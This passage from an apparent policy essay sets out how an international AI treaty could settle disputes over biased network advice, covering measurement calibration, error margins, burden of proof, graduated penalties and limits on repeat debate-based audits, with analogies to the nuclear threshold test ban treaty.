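Once a state knows which answer would help it, it will argue for rules that produce that answer. A treaty would therefore have to settle at least four things before anyone makes an accusation.

The threshold treaty fixed the limit but did not settle how to convert seismic magnitude to yield. It provided for an exchange of data to calibrate the test sites, but only after ratification, and American senators held up ratification partly because they doubted the measurements. The parties to an AI treaty should calibrate their measurements before ratifying it. For a dispute like the one over F, the treaty would also have to define how large a gap in advice is acceptable, how to choose the messages and how to switch features off.

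It would also need a margin for error. The superpowers agreed in advance that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. The Office of Technology Assessment compares this to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where the police ignore a reading of 58.7 but not one above 65. By this standard, an estimate would have had to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons before a violation of the 150-kiloton limit was considered likely. Similarly, the states could set the limit at a gap of 5 points but declare a violation only if the measured gap exceeded 11. With a standard error of 3 points, a network exactly at the limit would fail about 2% of the time, and one with a true gap of 22 points would almost always fail. However, a network with a true gap of 11 points would pass half the time.

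The treaty must include a draw rule that specifies which side wins if neither proves its case, which means deciding who bears the burden of proof for each kind of claim. Otherwise, the loser can call any verdict inconclusive.

The consequences of a verdict should match the strength of the evidence. After one "violation" verdict, with a 31% chance of being right, the owner might have to accept closer inspection or suspend the disputed use of the network. Daley suggests enhanced inspection and suspension of market access as graduated penalties. Severe or irreversible measures should wait for further evidence from a different source. The Office of Technology Assessment also distinguishes breaches that resemble traffic offences from those that resemble serious crimes. Giving foreign programmers poor advice should not carry the same penalty as planning an attack on a power grid.

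Either state should be able to ask for a second debate. Rerunning the first one unchanged would correct only random mistakes, so the second should use different judges, new messages, another method of intervention and, if possible, an interpreter from a third country. If its errors were independent of the first debate's, a second "violation" verdict would raise the probability of a violation from 31% to 64%, and a "clean" verdict would return it to the original 10%.

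The treaty must also limit the number of repeat debates and count every result. If B needed only one victory and could keep requesting debates until it won, a clean network would have about a 67% chance of losing at least one of five independent debates. If one favorable verdict were enough to clear the network, A could keep demanding debates until it got one.
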